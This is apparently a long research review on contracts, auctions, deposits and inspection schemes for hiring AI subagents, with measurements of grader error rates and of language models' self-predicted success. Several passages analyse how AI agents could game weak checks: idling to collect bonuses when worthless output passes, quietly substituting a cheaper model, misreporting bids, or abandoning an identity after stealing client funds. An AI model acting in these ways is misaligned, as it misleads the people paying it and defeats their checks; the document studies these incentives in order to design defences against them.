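Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, apply this auction to routing, the problem of choosing which language model should answer a query. Routers usually predict for themselves how well each model will do. Chen and colleagues leave the prediction to the providers, which know their models better, and make them bear the cost of being wrong. The auction runs as follows:

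1. The buyer announces V, the value of a good answer, and commits to a way of evaluating answers.
2. Each provider reports a probability that its answer will pass and a cost, which give it a score of V × p − c.
3. The provider with the highest score answers the query, unless no score is positive.
4. The buyer evaluates the answer as a pass (1) or a fail (0).
5. The winner receives V times that result, minus the runner-up's score H (or minus zero if no other score is positive). The others receive nothing.

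A provider's own report affects whether it wins but not what it is paid. If its true score is T, winning is worth T − H to it on average, so it wants to win exactly when T is above H. An honest report makes it win in exactly those cases, whatever the others bid. Exaggerating can only add wins where H is above T, which lose money on average. Understating could make it miss a profitable task.

The auction reveals a provider's score but not its reliability. A provider with p = 0.9 and c = 0.27 could just as well report p = 1 and c = 0.37, since both give a score of 0.63 when V is 1. The orchestrator therefore can't tell from the bid how often a subagent succeeds, which it may want to know, perhaps because a later step depends on the answer.

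The paper's new contribution is to account for two kinds of error. The buyer's evaluation can be wrong about whether an answer is good, and a provider can be wrong about whether the evaluation will pass it. Because payment depends on the evaluation, a provider does best to base its bid on its chance of passing, which may differ from its chance of being right. Honest bidding remains optimal as long as a provider could learn nothing more about its own chance of passing from its rivals' bids. If seeing those bids would shift its estimate by at most δ, it can gain at most V × δ by misreporting.

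Errors can still send a query to the wrong provider. Chen and colleagues measure how well a model's ability matches a task's difficulty and convert the match into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Both errors distort the match. Compared with an auction without errors, the average loss in total surplus is at most

2 × V × L × (M₁ + M₂),

where L is the steepest slope of the curve, M₁ is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the evaluation error and M₂ is that of the largest prediction error. The factor of 2 is there because the auction may underrate the provider that should have won and overrate the one that did. When the two errors pull in opposite directions, only the larger one counts.

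The bound is loose. In the paper's simulation, V is 20 and L is 1/4, so with errors of 0.3 on each side the bound allows a loss of 6, more than the 5.25 in surplus that the best provider could produce. The simulation has five providers, with success probabilities from 0.38 to 0.95 and costs from 9 to 13.8. The top two differ in surplus by 0.44, so small errors can change the winner. As evaluation error grew, surplus stayed close to the best achievable when providers bid on their chance of passing, but fell sharply when they ignored the evaluator's errors. Errors in one provider's predictions somewhat reduced surplus under both ways of bidding, but less when providers bid on their chance of passing.

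Chen and colleagues also tested the auction on RouterBench, a set of recorded answers and costs for 11 models of the GPT-4 generation. They used 70% of the questions from six benchmarks for training and 30% for testing. A small neural network for each model predicted from the question whether the model would answer correctly, and another judged the answers. The auction beat five existing routers on all six benchmarks, measured by average quality over a range of costs. Its lead over the best of them was largest on MBPP, a coding test (0.805 against 0.775), and negligible on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (0.8968 against 0.8965). When each provider's prediction also used its model's results on similar questions, the MBPP score rose to 0.82.

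In another test, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 determined some or all of each answer's score on coding and mathematics questions, and the auction again lost the least surplus. Under the auction, the buyer's computing time stayed at about 2.2 seconds as the number of models grew from 3 to 11, while a conventional router's rose from 4.3 to 16.4 seconds because it had to retrain for each new model.

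These tests show that splitting up the prediction routes queries well. They provide little evidence about incentives, because the providers were networks trained to predict accurately and could not misreport for profit. The auction also has a drawback for confidential work, since every candidate sees the query before the buyer chooses one.

### Who gets the gain

In the running example, the subagent bids against the known alternative. The alternative scores 0.4, the reliable type 0.63 and the cheap type 0.27. A reliable subagent wins, receives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for a success and pays 0.4 for a failure. A cheap subagent that bids honestly is outbid by the alternative, and if it lied to win, it would lose 0.13 on average.

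The right candidate always gets the task, and total surplus rises from 0.4 to 0.63 when the subagent is reliable. But the orchestrator still earns 0.4, the same as it would earn by ignoring the unknown subagent, and the reliable subagent keeps the other 0.23.

| Terms offered to the unknown subagent | Reliable type earns | Cheap type | Orchestrator's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus of 0.3, no deposit | 0 | Accepts, earns 0.06 | 0.378 |
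| 0.31 for success, loses 0.09 for failure | 0 | Gains nothing by accepting | 0.492 |
| Auction: 0.6 for success, loses 0.4 for failure | 0.23 | Would lose 0.13 | 0.400 |
| Minimum price of 0.6: 0.4 for success, loses 0.6 for failure | 0.03 | Would lose 0.33 | 0.480 |

The last row shows a compromise in which the orchestrator sets a minimum price for the task instead of waiting for a rival to bid the price up. To do this, it must know roughly what a reliable subagent can produce. Any minimum between 0.4 and 0.63 raises the orchestrator's profit, but above 0.63 even a reliable subagent refuses the task.

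Adding bidders has a similar effect. If there is no alternative and several unknown subagents compete, each with a 40% chance of being reliable, the auction earns the orchestrator 0.328 with two bidders, 0.397 with three and 0.613 with ten. When subagents can't be made to pay, the orchestrator can earn at most 0.378, however many compete. The results differ because competition over the bonus favours subagents with low c/p, while this auction favours those with high p − c, which is what the orchestrator wants.

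The drawback is a larger penalty. A winner that fails pays the runner-up's whole score, so with two reliable bidders it risks losing 63 cents on a one-dollar task. The orchestrator can't avoid this by adding 63 cents to the payments for both success and failure. The winner would then receive one dollar for a success and nothing for a failure, so the orchestrator would make no profit and every cheap subagent would have a reason to bid.

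Chen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that each provider keep a prefunded reserve from which the buyer can collect. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover capped penalties or payments that never go below zero. An orchestrator that caps the penalty at what a small vendor can afford therefore loses the theory's guarantee of honest bids.

### Who can post a deposit

A deposit deters only someone who would otherwise keep the money. A firm that sells a subagent fits that description, since it pays the deposit from its own funds. (A firm that overrates its product may post the deposit anyway.)

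Some agents hold money in their own accounts and can pay a deposit without asking anyone. If the deposit is forfeited, the loss falls on whoever funded the account. If the agent takes any job it can find and its operator tops up the balance automatically, the deposit does not screen out unreliable agents until the operator notices the losses and steps in.

Deposits, like bonuses, are pointless when the same operator runs both the orchestrator and its subagents. A subagent with no money has nothing to deposit, and the threat of losing credits would deter it only if it acted to protect them.

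Vendors should pay deposits in advance because a vendor that owes money after a failure can disappear. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies markets where an agent can abandon its identity and return under a new one. It focuses more on theft than on failed work, and theft calls for much larger deposits. In its model, an agent handles clients' money for a fee and can steal some of it. Suppose the agent can steal all of it, the fee is 10% of the money it handles, tying up a deposit costs it 5% of the deposit, and a new identity is free. If the agent ignores the future, theft pays better than honest work unless the deposit exceeds 0.9/0.95, or about 95%, of the money it handles.

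### Small and new vendors

A new vendor with a reliable product and no track record may welcome the chance to post a deposit, because doing so shows confidence in the product in a way that a less reliable rival can't profitably copy. But requiring a deposit selects for reliability only among vendors who can afford it.

Tying up a nine-cent deposit for an hour at 10% annual interest costs only about a ten-thousandth of a cent, but the burden grows with the number of tasks and the size of the deposit. A vendor running 10,000 one-dollar tasks at once would have $900 locked up at nine cents each. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing economies of AI agents, would require a deposit of about 3.76 times the task's value for high-risk tasks, or $37,600 if all 10,000 were high-risk. Its designers accept that this is prohibitive for small operators.

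Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work less profitable, which can change how much effort an honest agent puts in. A marketplace could reduce this cost by paying interest on deposits.

*AgentCity* proposes letting agents pool their deposits under a manager. This helps small operators, but a careless manager could admit weak agents, and everyone in the pool would pay for their failures. Pooling also weakens the screening, because a weak agent has less reason to stay away if most of the money it would lose by failing belongs to others.

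An insurer could put up the money instead. The Agentic Risk Standard, a protocol that researchers proposed in April 2026, follows this approach for some tasks. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions*, it was inspired by arrangements such as construction firms' performance bonds. For ordinary work such as writing code, a third party holds the client's payment until someone has verified the result. When an agent has to handle a client's money, an underwriter assesses the task and takes on the risk. The underwriter then faces the hidden-type problem, since it has to work out which agents are likely to fail. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers see pricing that risk accurately as the bottleneck.

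### Staking for AI agents in practice

On blockchains, a deposit is called a stake, and taking it away is called slashing. Two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain describe how agents can find and hire each other, and neither requires a subagent to put up money. In Crapis, Lim and colleagues' *ERC-8183* (2026), the client locks up the payment, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid. A provider whose work fails goes unpaid, as in the limited-liability contract of the earlier sections. The draft lets developers attach extra rules, and one of its examples is an auction in which the client is expected to choose the lowest bidder. In the running example, the lowest bidder would be the cheap type. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* provides registries for agents' identities, feedback and validation. It mentions validators that put up stakes and rerun an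 agent's work to check it, but leaves it to others to set the penalties.

Developers are trying to fill the gap. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, would require every contract between agents to include liability for undelivered results and would pass that liability down to subcontractors. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) would limit selection to agents that post a bond, then take the first to qualify or draw one at random. The bond is the only screening, as in the nine-cent contract.

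In the discussion of *ERC-8004* on an Ethereum forum, a developer describes AgentChain, a prototype in which a worker locks up collateral and anyone may dispute its result. The two sides narrow the dispute to a single step of the computation, and the loser forfeits its money. This process can prove that the worker ran the program it claimed to run, but not that the answer is useful. *Bazaar* (2026), a hackathon project, takes money from an AI service's deposit and refunds the buyer if the buyer's own agent grades the work as poor.

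An orchestrator that grades the work itself and keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to cheat. Under the nine-cent contract, it would gain 40 cents by failing a good result, 31 from the payment it saved and 9 from the deposit. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), a position paper from a blockchain project, reports that both Ethereum drafts are in use on several blockchains, but that who should receive a provider's bond when the work goes wrong is still undecided. Who receives the deposit hardly matters for screening. If nobody received the forfeited deposits in the running example, the cheap type would still stay away and the orchestrator's average profit would fall only from 0.492 to 0.488.

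The closest thing to a working example is Numerai, a hedge fund that trades on predictions submitted by outsiders. According to its *Staking* page, participants stake the company's own currency on a model for one round at a time, then get the stake back plus a payout or minus a loss. Participants can now have AI agents do the research behind their models. Unlike *AgentCity*'s pools, Numerai does not let anyone stake on another participant's model, because it considers a stake a credible signal of quality only when people risk their own money.

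## Errors and costs in checking the work

The contracts described so far assume a check that is free and never wrong. If the check sometimes passes worthless work, a subagent can get paid without making an effort, and the orchestrator has to pay more to make effort worthwhile. If a better check costs money, the orchestrator also has to decide when to buy it.

### When worthless work can pass

Let q be the false-pass rate, the chance that worthless output passes the check, and let p be the chance that a subagent passes if it works. With a bonus b, working earns p × b − c on average and idling earns q × b. The subagent works only if

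b ≥ c/(p − q),

which replaces c/p as its critical value. At q = 0.1, the critical value is 0.27/0.8 = 0.3375 for the reliable type and 0.03/0.2 = 0.15 for the cheap type, up from 0.3 and 0.1.

Suppose when a subagent works, all its passes are genuine. If the orchestrator kept its old bonus of 0.3, the reliable type would stop working, because it would earn 0.03 by idling and nothing by working. The orchestrator's average profit would fall from 0.378 to 0.114. A bonus of 0.3375 would get both types to work again and raise the average profit to 0.358.

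At that bonus, an idle subagent earns 0.1 × 0.3375, or about 3.4 cents, per one-dollar task. Even if accepting worthless output did no other harm, the orchestrator would lose money once more than about 91% of the subagents it hired had been registered only to collect this bonus.

A deposit can deter them. With a deposit of 0.09 and a payment of 0.31, an idle subagent earns

0.31 × q − 0.09 × (1 − q) = 0.4q − 0.09,

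which is negative only while q is below 0.225. At q = 0.1 it loses 5 cents per task. If half of all worthless output passed, the deposit would have to be about 34 cents.

Checks also reject good work. Let r be the chance of that, let g be the chance that a subagent's work is good, and suppose that failed attempts pass as often as idle output does. The subagent then passes with probability p = g × (1 − r) + (1 − g) × q. Subtracting q leaves g × (1 − q − r), so its critical value is

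c / (g × (1 − q − r)).

Statisticians call 1 − q − r Youden's index. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of grading errors that occur when developers train language models on automatically graded answers. They report that, if the errors are random, this index scales the signal the model learns from.

An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024), derives the same kind of formula for a firm that might secretly answer with a cheaper model than the buyer expects. The buyer knows how often each model passes, but has only an upper bound on the difference in running costs. The paper proves that the contract with the smallest maximum payment corresponds to the best statistical test of whether the firm used its top model. With a pass-or-fail check and one cheaper alternative, the payment is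 the cost bound divided by p − q, where q is now the cheaper model's pass rate.

Results-based contracts have been calculated for the Llama 2 generation of models. The easier of two sets of coding problems required the larger payment because the biggest model outperformed the others by less on that set. Not knowing the firm's exact costs raised the payments for code by about 15%.

### How often automated checks are wrong

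*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a grader with high overall accuracy can still have a high false-pass rate, q. If nine results in ten are good, a grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its q is 100%. To calculate a bonus, the orchestrator needs to know how often the grader accepts wrong work and how often it rejects good work.

The table applies measured rates to the running example. The rates for legal questions come from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which compared a language model's grades with human grades on questions that had official answers. The others come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. The calculation assumes that idle output passes as often as an honest wrong answer, and that the orchestrator discards whatever the check rejects.

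| Check | Wrong work accepted | Good work rejected | Bonus needed | Idle subagent earns | Orchestrator's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect check | 0% | 0% | 0.300 | 0 | 0.378 |
| Fixed rules, mathematics answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.335 | 0 | 0.322 |
| Language model, legal questions | 3.2% | 15.0% | 0.367 | 0.012 | 0.285 |
| Weak language model, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.396 | 0.078 | 0.276 |
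| Language model, mathematics answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.598 | 0.201 | 0.090 |

With the error rates in the last row, the nine-cent deposit would attract the wrong subagents. A reliable subagent would pass only 79% of the time and lose 4.5 cents per task, so it would refuse. An idle one would earn 4.4 cents, and a cheap one that worked would earn 7.5 cents. To keep out the cheap type without driving away the reliable one, the orchestrator would need a deposit of about 36 cents and a payment of about 44 cents.

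The safest checks for this purpose use rules to compare a short answer with a known one. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checks accept are correct. The checks usually err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. On average, they accept 86 to 93% of correct mathematics answers, but only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. A wrong rejection raises the bonus a subagent needs, but it doesn't pay a subagent that did no work.

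Language models used as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, 60 to 65% of the errors made by the three best were acceptances of wrong answers. But some judges are strict. *D3-Gym* (2026), which presents a set of tasks in data-driven science, compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with a human's on 52 outputs. The model rejected all 21 bad outputs and four of the 31 good ones. With only 21 bad outputs, a judge that accepts 10% of bad work would still reject them all about one time in nine.

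Long reports and large coding jobs are harder to judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models on rubrics for both kinds of work and found substantial noise even in the best models' verdicts. A majority vote over several verdicts helped, with diminishing returns. Extra votes probably add little, partly because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges were only about as useful as two independent ones.

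A check can also get worse as subagents improve, because their wrong answers become more convincing. In another surveyed study, a judge without a reference answer accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% from strong ones.

#### Tests for code

Tests work well for short, self-contained programs, especially when the tests are designed to catch mistakes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 fixes to competition-style programs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and found four of them wrong. It also cites a sample of 101 programs from the same source, of which 6.5% were wrong.

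Tests can pass wrong fixes to large existing programs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The bug involved missing values in either of two inputs, but the test covered only the case where both had missing values, so a wrong fix passed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how often faulty fixes pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. They wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 fixes that had passed the original ones. The fixes came from 30 leading coding agents, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of the fixes, or 19.8%.

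That percentage is the share of passing fixes that are wrong, whereas q is the share of wrong fixes that pass. The 30 agents attempted 15,000 fixes, and 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those and the 2,184 newly rejected fixes were wrong, the original tests passed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong fixes, so q was about 36%.

The estimate depends on the new tests being right. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their tests required details of the reference fix that a valid alternative might lack, and they corrected those tests before counting. Manual inspection can also be inconclusive. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another audit, which covered 877 passing fixes. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 as wrong, and an automated comparison with the reference fixes flagged 260 as suspicious. When people inspected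 77 of the suspicious fixes, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. Wu and colleagues warn against pooling such figures, because each study starts from a different set of fixes.

A subagent that returned the program unchanged would fail, because some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed. The 36% applies to serious attempts that went wrong. The tests therefore catch a vendor that does nothing but often miss the mistakes of one that quietly uses a smaller model.

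#### Checks that models write

Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until every piece has a test, but this depends on someone writing good tests. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check other agents' work. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79 to 96% of the bad work but accepted only 21 to 70% of the good work. The models did best on tasks that consisted of calling software tools, where their programs accepted an average of 79% of good work, compared with 40% for code.

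*SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) tried model-written tests on many right and wrong fixes for the same bug. With the best configuration, the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix in 59% of tasks. They also classified all the other fixes correctly in only 9% of tasks.

Formal proofs are safer, but only if someone states the theorem correctly. An audit cited by Gupta and Joshi produced 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. An orchestrator that writes its own formal statements may therefore pay for a valid proof of a statement that differs from the theorem it intended.

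### Buying a closer look

An orchestrator can often buy a better check, such as a stronger judge, a longer set of tests or a human reviewer. Suppose the free check in the running example has q = 0.1 and a perfect check costs d. The perfect check lets the orchestrator cut the bonus from 0.3375 back to 0.3, which saves about 2 cents per task on average. Buying it for every task is therefore worthwhile only if d is less than about 2 cents. If the orchestrator skips results that have already failed the free check, it buys the perfect check for only 54% of all results, and can pay up to 3.75 cents for each one.

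(If vendors can post deposits, a deposit of about 3.4 cents makes idling unprofitable at this q without any inspection.)

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study this kind of arrangement in general. A provider secretly chooses one of several models, each with its own running cost. The buyer sees a free first signal k, such as the length of the answer, and may then pay d(k) for a closer evaluation, which gives a result j. The contract specifies three things in advance:

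- which signals lead to an inspection;
- the payment s(k) when the buyer does not inspect;
- the payment t(k, j) when it does.

Payments cannot be negative. The buyer knows how likely each signal and result is under each model, so the problem is hidden effort, and the contract does not have to sort providers by ability.

The cost of inspection can use up the buyer's entire gain from the work. In one example, the good model costs the provider 1 and produces a result worth 2, while a useless model costs nothing. The buyer learns nothing from the first signal, and an inspection costs 1. To get the good model, the buyer must pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, so the buyer gains nothing. When checking is free, a contract that gives the provider a fixed share of the result's value always earns the buyer something.

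#### When the best contract is hard to find

Once the buyer has decided which signals to inspect, a linear program gives the best payments. Choosing the signals is harder, because 30 signals have about a billion combinations. Saig and colleagues assume that better evaluations are relatively more likely with more expensive models, and find two cases that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

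In one case, the number of models or the number of possible evaluation results is fixed. With a fixed number of models, there is at least one best contract under which the buyer inspects no more signals than there are models, so the algorithm has few combinations to try. In the other case, the buyer wants the most expensive model, and the closer evaluation is independent of the first signal for any given model. The best contract then needs to pay for only one signal and one result.

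Outside these cases, getting within any constant factor of the best profit is NP-hard. The proof uses a provider with many ways to cheat, each of which the buyer can detect by inspecting either of two signals. To deter all of them as cheaply as possible, the buyer must find the smallest set of signals that includes at least one of the two for each way of cheating. This is the vertex cover problem, which is known to be hard. Without the assumption about expensive models, even the independent case becomes NP-hard.

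#### Inspecting at random

In theory, the orchestrator can cut the cost of checking almost to zero by inspecting only a random sample of results and raising the bonus to match. Suppose the perfect check in the running example costs 10 cents, too much to justify running it on every result that passes the free check. The orchestrator could inspect 1% of those results and pay a bonus only when an inspected result passes. With a bonus of $30 instead of 30 cents, a working subagent would earn the same on average as before, and an idle one would earn nothing. Inspections would cost the orchestrator about a twentieth of a cent per task. As in Bollini and colleagues' two-task example, the orchestrator could always do slightly better with a rarer and larger bonus, so no best contract exists.

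Saig and colleagues call such contracts impractical because the promised payments would exceed any real buyer's budget and deter even a slightly risk-averse provider. They consider two restrictions, either of which ensures that a best contract exists.

In one setting, the buyer cannot commit to how often it will inspect, so the provider believes the buyer will inspect some of the time only if the buyer is indifferent between inspecting and not. In the other, an inspection can never raise the payment. This limit suits code review, where a closer look tends to reveal faults.

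Random inspection can still help under these restrictions, but it saves less. In one of the paper's examples, the buyer's total expected cost falls from 6.6 with a fixed inspection rule to 6.375 with the capped payment and 6.315 without commitment. In the running example, with an inspection price of 3.75 cents, the buyer's best contract with the capped payment involves inspecting about half of the passing results and saves less than a tenth of a cent per task.

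#### Calculations with language-model data

Saig and colleagues calculated the best contracts for two sets of recorded results. The first came from AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. Checking whether an answer was longer than 250 characters was free, and a human comparison with the reference answer cost 30 cents. A favourable comparison was worth $2 to the buyer.

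Under the best contract, the buyer paid 3 cents for any long answer, sent short answers to a human for inspection, and paid 47 cents for each one the human preferred. The buyer earned $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that used each evaluation for either every answer or none. The provider received about 5 cents on average for computation that cost it half a cent, because GPT-4o's answers are hard to distinguish from GPT-4o Mini's using these signals. A real provider could also tune its model to write longer answers, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

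The second calculation used six OpenAI models' success rates on SWE-bench. The buyer saw the results of two tests and could pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the buyer's best choice was to order the extra tests after two successes. At higher prices, it was best to order them only after two failures, which are rarer with the best model, and at still higher prices it was best never to order them.

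None of these contracts was tried on real providers, so the calculations show what the contracts would achieve if providers maximised profit. The second calculation also treats any work that passes the tests as correct. Saig and colleagues write that passing unit tests without a correct program is generally very hard, but stronger tests on SWE-bench Verified suggest that wrong fixes pass fairly often.

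### Reports before the work is finished

The orchestrator may also learn something before the subagent finishes, for instance from a plan or a first draft. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) models a two-stage task. The agent makes a hidden choice of effort, the principal sees an intermediate state, and the agent then makes a second hidden choice that affects the final result. The principal can pay the agent for reaching a good intermediate state, or end the task at a bad one and pay nothing.

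In one example of an intermediate payment, a student writes a program that is worth 5 to a teacher if it works. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing a mid-term presentation. Without that effort, the student always fails the presentation. If the student passes, the program will work without further effort, while if the student fails and does nothing more, it still has a 10% chance of working.

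If the teacher pays only for the final result, the student succeeds with probability 0.91 after early effort and 0.1 without it. The payment must be 1.8/(0.91 − 0.1), or about 2.22, and the teacher earns 2.53. If the teacher instead pays when the student passes the presentation, a payment of 1.8/0.9 = 2 is enough because an idle student can never pass it, and the teacher earns 2.75. The intermediate report is useful here because its false-pass rate is lower than that of the final result.

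Ending the task early also removes the temptation to skip early effort and rely on a later rescue. In a second example, a worker can make a costly early effort, or skip it and try to rescue the task later with a 60% chance of success. If the principal pays only for the final result, its best option is to let the worker skip the early effort, and it earns 1.2. If the principal can stop the task after a bad interim evaluation, the worker has no chance of a rescue, so it makes the early effort and the principal earns about 1.8.

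Intermediate reports do not always help. If the final result already reveals which intermediate state the agent reached, neither kind of contract improves on payment at the end. If the intermediate state depends only on luck, paying for a good one is pointless, but stopping at a bad one can still save money. An orchestrator that asks for a draft therefore gains most when an idle subagent could not have produced it. A language model can write a plausible plan with little effort, so it is better to pay for a first module that passes its own tests.

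## Whether subagents know their own reliability and respond to payment

Deposits and menus sort subagents by what they believe about their own reliability. A cheap subagent that expects to fail seven times in ten sees no gain in the nine-cent contract. If it overrates itself, it expects a profit and accepts, and the orchestrator hires a subagent that the deposit should have kept out.

### What a mistaken belief costs

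Suppose the cheap type succeeds three times in ten but believes that it succeeds six times in ten. Under the nine-cent contract, which pays 0.31 for a success, it expects to earn

0.6 × 0.31 − 0.4 × 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.12,

although in fact it will only break even. To keep it out, the orchestrator has to raise the deposit until the cheap type expects no profit by its own estimate, and raise the success payment so that the reliable type still breaks even. This takes a deposit of 0.45 and a payment of 0.35:

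Reliable: 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.45 − 0.27 = 0

Cheap, by its own estimate: 0.6 × 0.35 − 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.03 = 0

The deposit is five times as large as before, and it grows quickly as the belief gets worse.

| What the cheap type believes p to be | Deposit needed | Payment for success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
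| 0.9 | No deposit works | – |

In the last row, the cheap type thinks it is as reliable as the reliable type and much cheaper to run. It therefore expects a profit of 24 cents from any contract that covers the reliable type's costs, however large the deposit.

Underconfidence also does harm. A reliable subagent that estimates its chance of success at 0.8 expects to lose 4 cents on the nine-cent contract, so it refuses. To hire it and still keep out a cheap type that estimates its own reliability accurately, the orchestrator needs a deposit of about 11 cents and a payment of about 37 cents. The reliable subagent then earns nearly 5 cents more than it expected.

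### Predictions about coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how well language models predict their own success. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately tried to solve them. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't work out a solution before giving an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate.

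Most of the models could still tell tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail better than chance. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task that it solves than to one that it fails. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. More capable models generally did not score higher, but in the Claude family overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise as the models improved. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

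A vendor that knows the size of the overconfidence can correct for it, for instance by subtracting 20 points from every estimate. This doesn't work for poor discrimination, because the estimates lack the information needed to separate likely successes from likely failures.

#### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, each model worked as a contractor that earned $1 for a correct program and paid $1 for an incorrect one. It received nine offers in sequence. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether the program was correct. The earlier offers and results stayed in its context window.

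Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none of them could. They built 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would therefore make nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 per sequence.

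Some models learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and by the fifth offer accepted about half, which is the right proportion. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Profits rose considerably for the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They got only slightly better at picking out the solvable tasks. After eight offers, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

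The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. Barkan and colleagues grouped the offers by how much profit the model had made so far and looked for a cutoff in each group, with the model accepting above it and declining below it. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At a cutoff of p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

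where w is the profit so far and u(w) is how much the model values it. A risk-neutral contractor would have a cutoff of 0.5. Solving for u showed that every model valued more money above less and was averse to risk, which explains why a small drop in confidence led some of them to decline many more contracts.

These contracts work like a deposit of $1. The models responded to the terms much as contract theory assumes, but they used the wrong probability. The prompt also instructed them to maximise profit and to be more careful after failures, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would respond to a dollar without such instructions.

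#### Predictions during a task

The third experiment tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated its chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, so their AUROC rose at first. Later their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and AUROC fell below its starting level. Estimates made after submission discriminated significantly better than the first estimates for only four of the ten models. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

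### Measurements on newer models

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success. Estimates made after reviewing the finished fix were far too high. Estimates made before the work started, from the bug report and the existing code, were slightly better at telling successes from failures for all three models, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Seeing a plausible fix may have raised the reviewer's estimates.

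In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict their success on 93 easier tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Most of the models underestimated their success.

| Model | Tasks | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro, after the work | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro, after the work | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro, after the work | 61% | 27% |
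| GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Lite, before the work | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Lite, before the work | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Lite, before the work | 77% | 81% |

The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable, because the prompts and timing differed. Fradkin and Krishnan's prompt also asked about a single attempt, while the recorded results came from runs in which the models could test and revise their work, which may partly explain the low estimates. Even so, the estimates vary much less with difficulty than the results do. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was 54 points lower, but its average estimate fell by only about 15 points.

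For screening, the differences between models matter more than the average error. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved the same share of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, but their estimates of their own success rates were 30 points apart. Fradkin and Krishnan converted the estimates into bids for contracts with a $2 penalty for failure. Ignoring computing costs, a model with an estimated success rate of 93% breaks even at a payment of about 15 cents, while one with an estimate of 63% breaks even at $1.16. At their actual success rate, both models would break even at about 48 cents. In simulated auctions where the buyer's highest acceptable price was a random amount up to $1, Gemini won 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5%.

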